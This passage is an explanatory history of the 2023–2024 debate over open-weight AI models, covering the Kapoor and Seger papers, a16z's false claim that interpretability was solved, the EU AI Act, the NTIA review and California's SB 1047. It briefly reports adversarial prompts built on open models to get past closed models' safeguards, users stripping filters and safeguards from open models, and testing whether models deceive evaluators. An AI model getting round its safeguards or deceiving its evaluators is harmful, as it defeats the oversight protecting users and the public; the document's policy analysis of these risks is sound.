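The history of software mostly supports him, although someone has to look for flaws to find them. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the open-source encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014, but the repair took only a few lines of code.

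An example in the paper by Kapoor and colleagues helps explain why this works for code. In Zephyr, an open-source operating system, one line copied incoming data into memory without checking that the data would fit. An attacker could send too much and overwrite whatever came next in memory, possibly with their own instructions. A programmer who reads that line can see the mistake and fix it by adding a length check.

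If Llama 2 helps somebody plan a fraud, its developer can't fix the problem by correcting one line of code or one weight, because the behaviour comes from billions of weights working together. The developer has to train the model further and test whether the problem has gone away.

Defenders of open models had better evidence for a narrower claim, that auditors can evaluate a model more fully when they have its weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) cites research by Stephen Casper and others on this kind of access. With the weights, auditors can run stronger attacks on the model, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it to see what else it could learn to do. This is a good reason to give auditors the weights, as Seger and colleagues also wanted, but it doesn't show that everyone should have them.

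Public release can help people outside any vetting scheme, and sometimes it helps attackers too. Kapoor and colleagues list a 2023 study by Andy Zou and others that used open models to develop prompts that also got past the safeguards of closed ones. The companies behind the closed models learned about a weakness they might otherwise have missed, but so did anyone who wanted to exploit it. Seger and colleagues gave this as one reason openness might favour attackers more in AI than in software.

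### The claim that the black-box problem was solved

The analogy with software would be much stronger if people could read a model's weights and work out how it reaches its answers. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a16z's letter to President Biden acknowledged that people worried about AI safety often describe models as black boxes, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The letter did not name any of these advancements.

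Casado repeated the claim in his Senate statement on 6 December 2023, a month after the letter. His sentence matches the letter's almost clause by clause, but the wording differs, with "solved this problem" replacing "resolved this issue". Someone had therefore reworded the sentence without removing the false claim. The claim comes at the end of Casado's paragraph on peer review, where it answers the objection that reviewers can't understand what they are reviewing.

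The firm also made the claim to the British House of Lords. techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* gives July to September 2023 as the period for submitting evidence, which would put this version before the letter to Biden. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, however, describes this version as later than the letter. The text looks like an adaptation of an American document. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* shares a long passage on China with Casado's Senate statement. It changes several references to the United States into references to Britain, but still says that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

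Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI models, rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false and that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". In February 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that no AI researcher would support it, according to the archive in Scene Wiki's *A16Z*. He thought the firm either did not understand the basics of a field it was investing in or was committing perjury. He overlooked the possibility that people had approved the text without checking it.

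A demonstration by the independent laboratory Transluce in late 2024 gives an idea of how far the field had advanced a year after the letter. The researchers used a small version of Llama 3.1, which wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. They had already recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each part of the model and trained another AI to summarise these records in English. When the model answered wrongly, some of the most active parts were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the parts linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

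This was impressive work, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, says he began to applaud. But explaining one mistake about decimals took a lot of effort. Transluce could do this work from outside Meta because Llama's weights were public, so a16z could truthfully have said that open models help researchers work on the black-box problem.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) set out the problems the field had yet to solve. The team included Nanda, several Anthropic researchers, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had herself defended open models. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance", which suggests that he also considers it unsolved.

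Casado later admitted, when pressed, that the statement was untrue. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who runs an AI start-up and had signed the letter to Biden, said he "hadn't proofread" it. He called the claim "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports both admissions and says that, as far as its authors know, nobody from the firm and none of the signers has corrected the record with either government. The authors campaign against building superhuman AI and have a strong motive to make the episode look bad, but Casado's statement is still on the Senate's website with the false sentence included.

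LeCun's signature is harder to explain than Carmack's. As a pioneer of neural networks, he would have known without hearing it from Nanda that they were hard to interpret. He may have skimmed the letter, or noticed the sentence and decided that it did not matter much in a letter he otherwise agreed with. Either way, the error stayed in even though at least one signer was qualified to catch it. The signers seem to have checked that they agreed with the conclusion, but not that each argument for it was true. If so, their signatures are poor evidence that they agreed on the facts.

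But the letter had only about fifteen signers, mostly from the coalition's business side. The people who signed Mozilla's statement never endorsed this claim, and Kapoor and colleagues were far more careful. Defenders of open models were also not the only people to make careless mistakes, since Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had misread a statistic about deepfakes in their own letter to Meta. The sentence may not have had much effect in Britain either. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI*, the inquiry heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, of which a16z's submission was a small part.

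### How Kapoor and colleagues measured marginal risk

The coalition's most careful evidence came from the paper that Kapoor and colleagues published in February 2024. It had 25 authors, mostly from universities. At least four had signed Mozilla's statement four months earlier: Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Joelle Pineau of Meta, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face. Two philanthropies and a Stanford institute paid for the work.

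The team adapted a method that computer-security specialists use to analyse threats. It has six steps, and phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away money or passwords, is a convenient example:

1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here it might be a criminal with little skill who uses an open model to write emails that look personal.
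2. **Measure the existing risk.** Find out how much harm phishing does without open models.
3. **Examine the existing defences.** Email services filter suspicious messages, and operating systems warn people about unsafe files.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Find out whether emails from an open model do more damage than those from people or closed models, for instance because more of them get past the filters.
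5. **Ask how easily defences could adapt.** The companies that run email services might use AI to improve their filters.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** An analyst might be assuming that writing the emails was what had limited criminals until now.

The fourth step, estimating how much risk an open model adds, is the most important and depends on the two steps before it. For example, an open model that writes a convincing phishing email has not added much risk if filters block that email just as they block one written by a person, or if a closed model would have written it too.

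Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which steps it covered. Six of the seven were incomplete, and four had no evidence of marginal risk. The phishing study, for example, described the threat clearly but did not analyse whether open models would help anyone get round email services' built-in protections.

The gaps were often practical. The study on disinformation estimated how much money a propagandist could save on writing, but left out the cost of distributing the material, including running fake accounts and hiding them from social media companies. Kapoor and colleagues thought this cost was probably much larger. The study on biological weapons did not compare the model's help with what people could already find online, or consider existing controls on buying the raw materials. Two other studies had found that language models did not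 significantly improve on the internet as a source of such information, and finding it may not be the hardest part of making a weapon.

The one complete study was about computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. The study found that these images still made up under 1% of the abuse material people shared on forums, which provided a baseline for measuring any growth.

The team also used the method to assess two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. Criminals can use AI to look for weaknesses in software, but Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had succeeded with an open model. They gave the faulty Zephyr code to both ChatGPT and Llama 2, and both found the mistake, so the open model provided no help that the closed one didn't. Software companies could use the same models to find and fix mistakes first. The team concluded that open models added little risk of this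 kind.

The team called the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people considerable and the harm already demonstrated. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with older technology. But users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, then share the fine-tuned model with people who had no technical skill. Closed models can refuse such requests, but users can easily remove the restrictions from open ones. Many open image models run on a phone or a laptop, so the team thought it was too late to stop them spreading. They recommended acting against the specially adapted models and the websites that distribute the images.

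This was an important concession from a group that included some of the best-known defenders of openness. It also makes their low estimate for software attacks more credible, since the same method produced a result they might not have wanted.

The finding that six of the seven studies did not measure marginal risk leaves open whether that risk is large or small. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete study was not necessarily flawed, only insufficient to show that open models increased the risk. They had also picked just one study for each kind of misuse, and some of the studies were not meant to compare open models with anything. Some people still treated the finding as a reason not to regulate. A commentary in Fortune (2024) suggested that the best policy for human welfare might be to invest aggressively in AI rather than "encumber it", and that until people understood its marginal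 risk they should recognise how much good it could do.

### Where Seger and colleagues disagreed

Seger and colleagues shared many of the goals of those who defended open models. They organised a large part of their paper around three benefits of openness: outsiders can evaluate models, research moves faster, and a few companies do not control the technology. For each benefit, they set out the argument for open release, asked how well it applied to highly capable models, and looked for a less risky way to get the same result. Some of the alternatives they suggested went beyond access for researchers, such as giving the public a democratic say in how companies develop AI, which would spread power without releasing the weights.

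They asked developers to assess the risks before each release, including what someone could turn the model into by fine-tuning it. Where the stakes were high enough, they wanted governments to enforce this through liability, licensing or fines. They did not want a permanent ban, because a model too dangerous to release today might become safe later, once society is better prepared or safeguards have improved.

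The two papers disagree on some empirical questions. Seger and colleagues expected increasingly capable models to help attackers more than defenders. Kapoor and colleagues thought defenders had the advantage in at least one area, finding software flaws, because they have better access to their own systems. The papers also differ on how much protection a closed model provides. Seger and colleagues treated a company's control over access as a real but imperfect safeguard. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that users can get around it and criticised researchers who assumed it worked without testing it.

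The seven papers that Kapoor and colleagues scored included one by Seger and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues found that it described the threat of cyberattacks only in broad terms and offered no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident. That is a fair criticism of a claim about 2023, but Seger and colleagues were mostly writing about models that did not exist yet and so could not have contributed to any incidents.

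The deeper disagreement was about which side should have to prove its case. Seger and colleagues wanted developers of highly capable models to show that release is safe enough, because nobody can reverse it. Kapoor and colleagues thought those seeking restrictions should have to show that the marginal risk is significant, and they asked policymakers to justify any rule that imposes a heavy burden on open developers. NTIA later took an approach much closer to that of Kapoor and colleagues.

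Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits of $1 billion a year but might let somebody carry out an attack costing $200 billion. Delaying the release for a year of testing that would reveal the danger costs $1 billion in lost benefits. The delay is worth it if the chance of an attack is 1%, because it avoids an expected loss of $2 billion, but not if the chance is 0.1%, because the expected loss is then only $200 million. Nobody in 2023 could say which percentage was closer to the truth, so the decision depended on how people thought that uncertainty should be handled.

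Each side could also point to a precedent. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared large-scale disinformation, and it found no evidence of misuse during that time. The fear looks like a false alarm, though a cautious person would say that the staged release worked as intended and had few drawbacks. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a filter against sexual images. The company could not take the model back when users quickly got around the filter and AI-generated pornography, including images of real people who had not consented, spread across the internet.

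### Extinction, present harms and concentrated power

Casado told the senators that people who predict the end of humanity offer "minimal or no data". LeCun compared regulating AI in 2023 to regulating commercial air travel in 1925. Viscount Camrose, a British technology minister, quoted the comparison in the House of Lords in November 2023 to explain why the government was gathering evidence before regulating (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023)).

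LeCun's choice of year weakens his comparison, because in 1926 the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, under which federal officials began to license pilots and certify aircraft. But he has a point, since by then aeroplanes had crashed often enough for officials to know what they were trying to prevent. Regulators could not learn from human extinction in the same way, because nobody would survive it.

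Casado was right that there was no record of AI causing a catastrophe on that scale, but this is weak evidence of safety because it would also be true the day before the first one. The useful evidence comes from smaller things that researchers can test, such as whether a model deceives its evaluators or can give someone real help in making a pathogen. Kapoor and colleagues did not try to settle the matter, and excluded AI takeover from their analysis in a footnote.

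Many AI-ethics researchers shared the investors' impatience with talk of extinction, but they wanted governments to deal with present harms, while the investors generally wanted governments to do less. Casado gave cybersecurity and the protection of consumer data as examples of "real and immediate challenges", but left out discrimination and fake sexual images. Fake sexual images were the clearest case Kapoor and colleagues found of open models making a harm worse. If the ethicists were right about how serious this harm was, the claim that openness makes AI safer had at least one large exception.

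The claim about concentrated power was the easiest for the groups to agree on. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* called on the government to draw on agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science as well as national security. The letter listed contacts at Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, but R Street, which favours free markets, was willing to publish it.

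Kapoor and colleagues offer some evidence for this claim. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. That is a small sum for Meta but far more than most university laboratories could pay. However, Kapoor and colleagues thought open models were unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power, and they described the economic benefits as largely undocumented. Members of the coalition were therefore asking their opponents to measure the harm of open models although nobody had properly measured the benefits.

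a16z in particular had two standards of evidence. In the same statement in which he complained about predictions without data, Casado warned that a few corporations with control of AI might manipulate society and rewrite history, and he gave no data for that either. Both dangers are worth thinking about before they happen, but an argument for taking one seriously in advance also applies to the other.

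*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, is more consistent. It grants, for the sake of argument, that AI could become powerful enough to be a catastrophic threat, then argues that limiting access might create a power imbalance "so severe that it leads to the destruction of society". It presents open release as a response to dangerous AI, so its argument does not require AI to be harmless. But a technology that would let a few people dominate everyone else could also do terrible damage in the hands of anybody who downloaded it. The argument therefore works only if the many people with good intentions can use their copies to stop the few with bad intentions, which Seger and colleagues doubted.

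### The evidence by 2026

Defenders of open models were still making the security argument in 2026. When technology companies signed a joint letter that July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that open models strengthen cybersecurity (Techmeme's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, a16z, and others sign a letter defending open-source AI*). Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, likewise argued that openness favours defenders over attackers (Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*). Both may be right about ordinary software flaws, which defenders can repair if they find them first. For other kinds of attack, whether openness favours defenders depends on whether a repair exists.

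Fine-tuning experiments since 2023 have mostly supported Seger and colleagues on safeguards. But these experiments measure how easily somebody could misuse a model, not how much harm people have done with one. To assess that harm, researchers still need to compare open models with closed models and older technology, as Kapoor and colleagues asked.

Their finding that open models added little to the risk of software attacks was provisional. It depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models in 2026 can do far more than Llama 2, so anyone who wants to use that finding now would have to repeat the six steps. Newer models do not affect the finding about sexual images in the same way, because people can still produce such images with the models they downloaded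 in 2022.

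## What the coalition did when laws were being written

People could sign a statement in favour of openness without deciding which rules they would accept, but lawmakers soon forced them to be more specific. Between late 2023 and September 2024, the European Union settled the terms of its AI Act, the US government considered restricting open weights, and California's legislature passed a safety bill for the largest models.

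### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a kind of product-safety law. Its strictest duties applied to particular uses of AI, and it had no rules for foundation models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added some. Its position of June 2023 would have required developers of these models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts, write technical documentation and register each model in an EU database. Parliament exempted many open-source AI components but not foundation models, so a developer who gave a model away would have had the same duties as one who sold access to it.

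That July, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, GitHub and three other organisations objected. They accepted some regulation of foundation models but wanted duties that a small open project could realistically meet.

In November, France and Germany went much further, joined by Italy. They opposed binding rules for foundation models altogether and proposed codes of conduct instead, which nearly ended the negotiations. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) thought they had good reason. He praised the Act's treatment of applications, such as software that sorts job applications or predicts crime, but complained that it put onerous reporting duties on developers of foundation models, including those who planned to release them openly. He also argued that the United States had much of the world's generative AI talent, and that other countries would find it harder to catch up if regulation slowed the spread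 of open models. This argument had more to do with national interest than with the values in Mozilla's statement.

This reason suited France, the home of Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in public that the Act should regulate products, not the models underneath them. Cédric O, an adviser to the company and a shareholder in it, had been in charge of digital policy in the French government until 2022. Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister who held that job in November 2023, had just signed Mozilla's statement. So had Mark Surman, who that month was telling US senators to be sceptical of anyone who wanted to regulate AI only at the application level, which was close to what Barrot's government was asking for.

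The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December. Under Article 53 of the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation requirement if they publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model.

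The exemption from paperwork does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of those models, whether open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Llama 2 took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train, about a twelfth of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released seven months after the deal, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. The exemption therefore helped most open developers, but it did not cover the kind of highly capable model that worried Seger and colleagues.

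In the resulting compromise, Parliament kept binding rules for foundation models, France and Germany spared most of those models the heaviest duties, and open developers got less paperwork. But within days President Macron complained that Europe was regulating its companies more strictly than its competitors regulated theirs. In February 2024 Mistral released its strongest model, Mistral Large, without the weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled because they had heard for months that looser rules would protect an independent European champion of open source.

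### The US federal review

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 left developers free to publish weights, but those above its computing threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety tests and how they protected the weights from theft. The order also gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about models with widely available weights and report back. It cited innovation as a benefit of these models and the possibility that users could remove their safeguards as a danger.

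The order had divided the signers of Mozilla's statement, but the consultation reunited many of the groups. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology sent the commerce secretary a letter with nearly 50 signatories, including science-policy think tanks, computer scientists and campaigners against housing discrimination. Kevin Bankston, an AI adviser to the Center, said the signatories ranged from progressive groups to "more market-oriented" ones.

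The signatories argued that open models benefit society, that officials should judge them by their marginal risk, and that the government should do more to promote openness. They also wanted policy to focus on AI applications instead of models. Where openness made a risk worse, they thought officials would have more success acting against how people deployed a model than restricting its publication. This focus on applications sounds more like Ng than like Surman's testimony four months earlier. It is compatible with that testimony if the signatories were only discussing limits on publication, since a government can impose duties on developers without stopping them from releasing weights. But a market-oriented signatory could easily read it as a case against regulating models at all.

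In July, NTIA, the agency that ran the consultation, advised against restrictions for the time being. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, decide which signs of danger to look for, and act if they appeared. This advice was very close to the letter's requests, and every group in the coalition could welcome it without accepting a new duty.

The agency's head, Alan Davidson, had been a vice-president at Mozilla and the director of New America's Open Technology Institute, and both organisations sent comments to the agency. His career doesn't show that they influenced the outcome, and the report was carefully reasoned. But if he had come from OpenAI and recommended restrictions, defenders of open models would probably have mentioned his background.

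### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill had its own coalition of three sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group concerned about harm from AI; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. The progressive group contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill.

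The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for a June hearing, put the operations threshold at roughly ten times the computing power of any model existing at the time. No open model was close to that threshold, and a start-up that downloaded Llama had no duties under the bill.

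A developer planning such a model had to write a safety plan, protect the model against intruders and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The legislators excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which was a limited version of the marginal-risk test the coalition had been asking for.

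California's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused injury or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty could be up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. Courts could also award damages or order a developer to stop the violation.

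The shutdown duty got most of the attention, but open developers had more reason to worry about being held responsible for what others did with their models. When testing a model, they had to consider how users might change it. The committee's analysis shows how difficult this was. According to leaked figures that it considered roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, yet fine-tuning on about 200,000 could begin to change a model's behaviour. The June draft made the original developer responsible even for versions that others fine-tuned with almost a third of the computing power set as the threshold for original training. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety over such a range.

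### How amendments changed the bill

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, and several changes answered complaints from open developers:

| Provision | Earlier in 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Copies held by the developer or a data-centre operator, with an obscure exception for open licences | Only training, models and copies that a developer controls |
| Exemption for safe models | Developers had to decide before training whether a model would have dangerous abilities | No exemption; all covered models need testing |
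| Responsibility for a fine-tuned model | Passed to whoever used more than 25% of the original computing power | Passes to whoever uses at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Statement to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no mention of perjury |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency and a nine-member board with one seat for the open-source community |

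The old exemption from the bill's duties had been nearly useless, because developers could not test a model they had not yet trained. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", and the committee agreed that it made little sense. But the committee removed the exemption instead of fixing it, even though critics had asked for one that was easier to get.

The final text has a gap, possibly a drafting mistake, that would have helped open developers. Read literally, its definition of a "covered model derivative" leaves out any copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less, and nearly all fine-tuning costs far less than that. Developers would still have had to explain how their tests dealt with fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, so they could not have ignored cheap modifications.

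Wiener thanked people in the open-source community for criticisms that had led to amendments, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. But the law would still have been harder to follow for a developer of a very capable open model than for a developer of a closed one. Both would have had to take reasonable care, but only the closed developer could have relied on filters and blocked accounts after release.

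### What the opponents objected to

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August. They supported the bill's goals, praised CalCompute and called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation", but they thought the bill needed major structural changes. They asked legislators to explain what "reasonable assurance" meant and to require the regulator to update its thresholds, so that the law would stop covering models that had proved harmless. They also argued that the developer of an open model can't control every user, just as the maker of a word processor can't stop somebody from typing a ransom note.

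The comparison with a word processor is fair for ordinary crime but weak for the harms in the bill. A word processor helps a kidnapper no more than a pen would, but under the final bill a catastrophe was a critical harm only if a model had caused or materially enabled it. The three organisations had a stronger argument when they asked for duties in proportion to what each developer could prevent, a point Surman had also made to the Senate.

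The AI Alliance had opposed the bill since May. Its *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that developers could not shut down a model once others had downloaded it, and asked legislators to limit duties to what developers controlled and to add exceptions for open source. The Alliance also said that more than 1,200 signers of Mozilla's statement and "twenty-five leading AI experts" supported its view that open source had historically been the more secure approach. The experts were almost certainly Kapoor and colleagues, who had not made that general claim.

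After the August amendments, the AI Alliance favoured a veto and wrote that its concerns from May remained. It did not mention that legislators had met its request to limit the shutdown duty to models under a developer's control.

The chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed attack in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. He argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened trade between states, and unnecessary because American law already banned biological weapons and large cyberattacks. He also insisted that it would affect start-ups, but he misdescribed the bill in several ways when making this argument.

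He pointed out that many AI start-ups had raised more than $100 million from investors, but raising that sum is different from spending it on computing power for one model. He wrote that three existing models exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and no covered models existed. He also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way". Under the bill's definition, a person who modified a model became its developer only by fine-tuning it on an enormous scale.

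The firm was right about one detail. Wiener had said that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control, but the bill at the time applied that limit only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself. This made little practical difference to open developers because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so copies on other people's computers were already exempt. Legislators later extended the limit to the covered model.

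Y Combinator organised a letter, signed by more than 130 start-up founders, which warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Transformer reports that Wiener called this "categorically false" and "a scare tactic". The claim came from the perjury clause, under which a developer could be prosecuted for lying to the state about a model's safety. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that perjury required a wilful act but argued, more reasonably, that company officers would be swearing to guesses about future harm. It expected the officers' lawyers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less informative.

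Free-market groups objected to regulating models in advance at all. The International Center for Law & Economics, the Abundance Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others conceded in a letter that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but they predicted the "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They also thought the $100 million threshold was arbitrary, because computing gets cheaper. If one company spent $110 million on a model and a competitor trained an equally good one for $90 million six months later, only the first would have any duties.

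That is a problem with a cost-based threshold, but it weakens their prediction. If costs fall that fast, open developers could soon match today's best models for less than $100 million and avoid the bill. The bill would be a problem for them only if they wanted to release models as advanced as the most expensive ones at the time.

Adam Thierer of R Street signed the free-market letter. In late August R Street also joined TechFreedom, the Bay Area Council and other groups in a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress, an industry group that calls itself centre-left, announced the letter in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) describes the signers as coming from "across the ideological spectrum". They acknowledged that the amendments were in good faith, but still objected that the bill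 regulated "model development instead of misuse". The groups named in the announcement were mostly business associations and free-market organisations, so their politics varied more than their interests. Mozilla, which had wanted changes to the bill, was not among them.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill in an August op-ed, writing that it was well-intended but would harm American innovation and that its "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. Fortune (2024) reported that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Astral Codex Ten quotes an article complaining that the op-ed was false about the kill switch and that neither Fortune nor the politicians who cited the op-ed disclosed Andreessen Horowitz's investment in World Labs. The investment is a good reason to check her claims. Legislators had limited the shutdown duty in June, so her warning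 about it was at least badly out of date by August.

### Democrats in Congress

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also opposed the bill. Part of the eight members' letter closely resembles one Mozilla and its partners sent a week earlier. Both groups said that developers would find it difficult or impossible to certify certain outcomes without harming users' rights, including privacy (Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes the passage). The members of Congress had probably read Mozilla's letter or received the same advice.

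Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, explained their position more fully four days later (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They welcomed the amendments and supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. But they thought that nobody yet knew how to test AI safety well enough to write such a law, and that federal controls on the physical materials for a weapon would do more good. They also pointed out that Californians could download a model released in another state.

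Lofgren and Eshoo cited Mozilla's joint statement on the importance of openness, a paper on AI safety co-written by Deborah Raji, and congressional testimony by the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI. They complained that the bill dealt with speculative misuse instead of demonstrated harm such as scams and non-consensual pornography. The AI-ethics researchers had made the same argument, but Lofgren and Eshoo were legislators who generally wanted regulation. Kapoor and colleagues, however, had found that open models contributed most clearly to non-consensual pornography, so a law that began with demonstrated harm might have started with open models.

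Lofgren and Eshoo also opposed the bill for nearly the opposite reason to Andreessen Horowitz. The firm objected that the bill would cover many start-ups. The two Democrats thought it was dangerous that only a few large companies would have to comply, because those companies might influence the regulator to protect their own power. Each objection could be reasonable, but changing the number of companies covered would have made one of the two problems worse.

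### What supporters replied

The Assembly committee wrote that the bill had produced "commentary, consternation, and misconception". It denied that the bill was a licensing scheme or would impose large costs on start-ups, and assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also stressed that the bill did not require licensing. They and two other professors called it "the bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024).

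Wiener answered the prediction that companies would leave California by saying that technology companies had predicted the same about the state's 2018 privacy law, and it had not happened. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*, writing that it was surprising to see them obstruct a state when Congress was stuck on AI regulation.

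Supporters were right that many critics had misdescribed the bill, but they had no equally good answer to Meta's argument that developers would stop releasing models if they feared responsibility for everything other people did with them. The final standard of reasonable care did not require developers to prevent every misuse, but nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable for a model whose safeguards any user could remove. A cautious company might well have kept its best model closed until another company had tested the law.

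The Berkeley professor Ion Stoica, who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that Chinese open models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. The bill never became law, but Chinese open models evidently became competitive anyway. By 2026, David Sacks was pointing to American start-ups that had built on them.

### Closed laboratories on both sides

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented the bill as a way for market leaders to keep out competitors. If closed laboratories had wanted a law that made open release harder, this was their chance to support one. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Their positions had little to do with whether they published weights:

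| Company | Release of its language models by mid-2024 | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Open weights for Llama | Opposed |
| Google | Open weights for the smaller Gemma models; Gemini closed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Current models closed | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Closed | Qualified support after amendments |
| xAI (Musk) | Open weights for Grok-1 | Musk supported it |

According to ThePrint, OpenAI said it opposed the bill because regulating AI should be left to the federal government and the bill would create legal uncertainty. Transformer found that all the major AI companies either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to trade groups that did, although companies don't always agree with their trade groups. IBM, which had founded the AI Alliance with Meta, fully opposed the bill.

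Astral Codex Ten concluded that the big companies' opposition proved the charge of regulatory capture "exactly wrong". Their opposition is strong evidence that OpenAI and Google did not want this law, but weaker evidence of what they might have wanted from Washington, where Sam Altman had proposed a licensing agency a year earlier. A company could oppose a state law because it wants a federal licence.

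Anthropic had first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It asked them to abolish the Frontier Model Division and reduce the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. It was therefore asking for a weaker regulator, although critics accused the laboratories of wanting a powerful licensing agency. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that legislators had accepted many of its changes and rejected many others. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It still worried about binding rules for auditors and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm.

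A critic could find self-interest in the same letter, because Anthropic wrote that it could comply without much trouble and that the bill would make companies adopt safety policies similar to its own. But the bill would have given it no obvious advantage over Google and OpenAI, its closest competitors. Both opposed the bill, and Anthropic wrote that both had such policies. It also expected the bill largely to exempt smaller companies.

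### Newsom's veto

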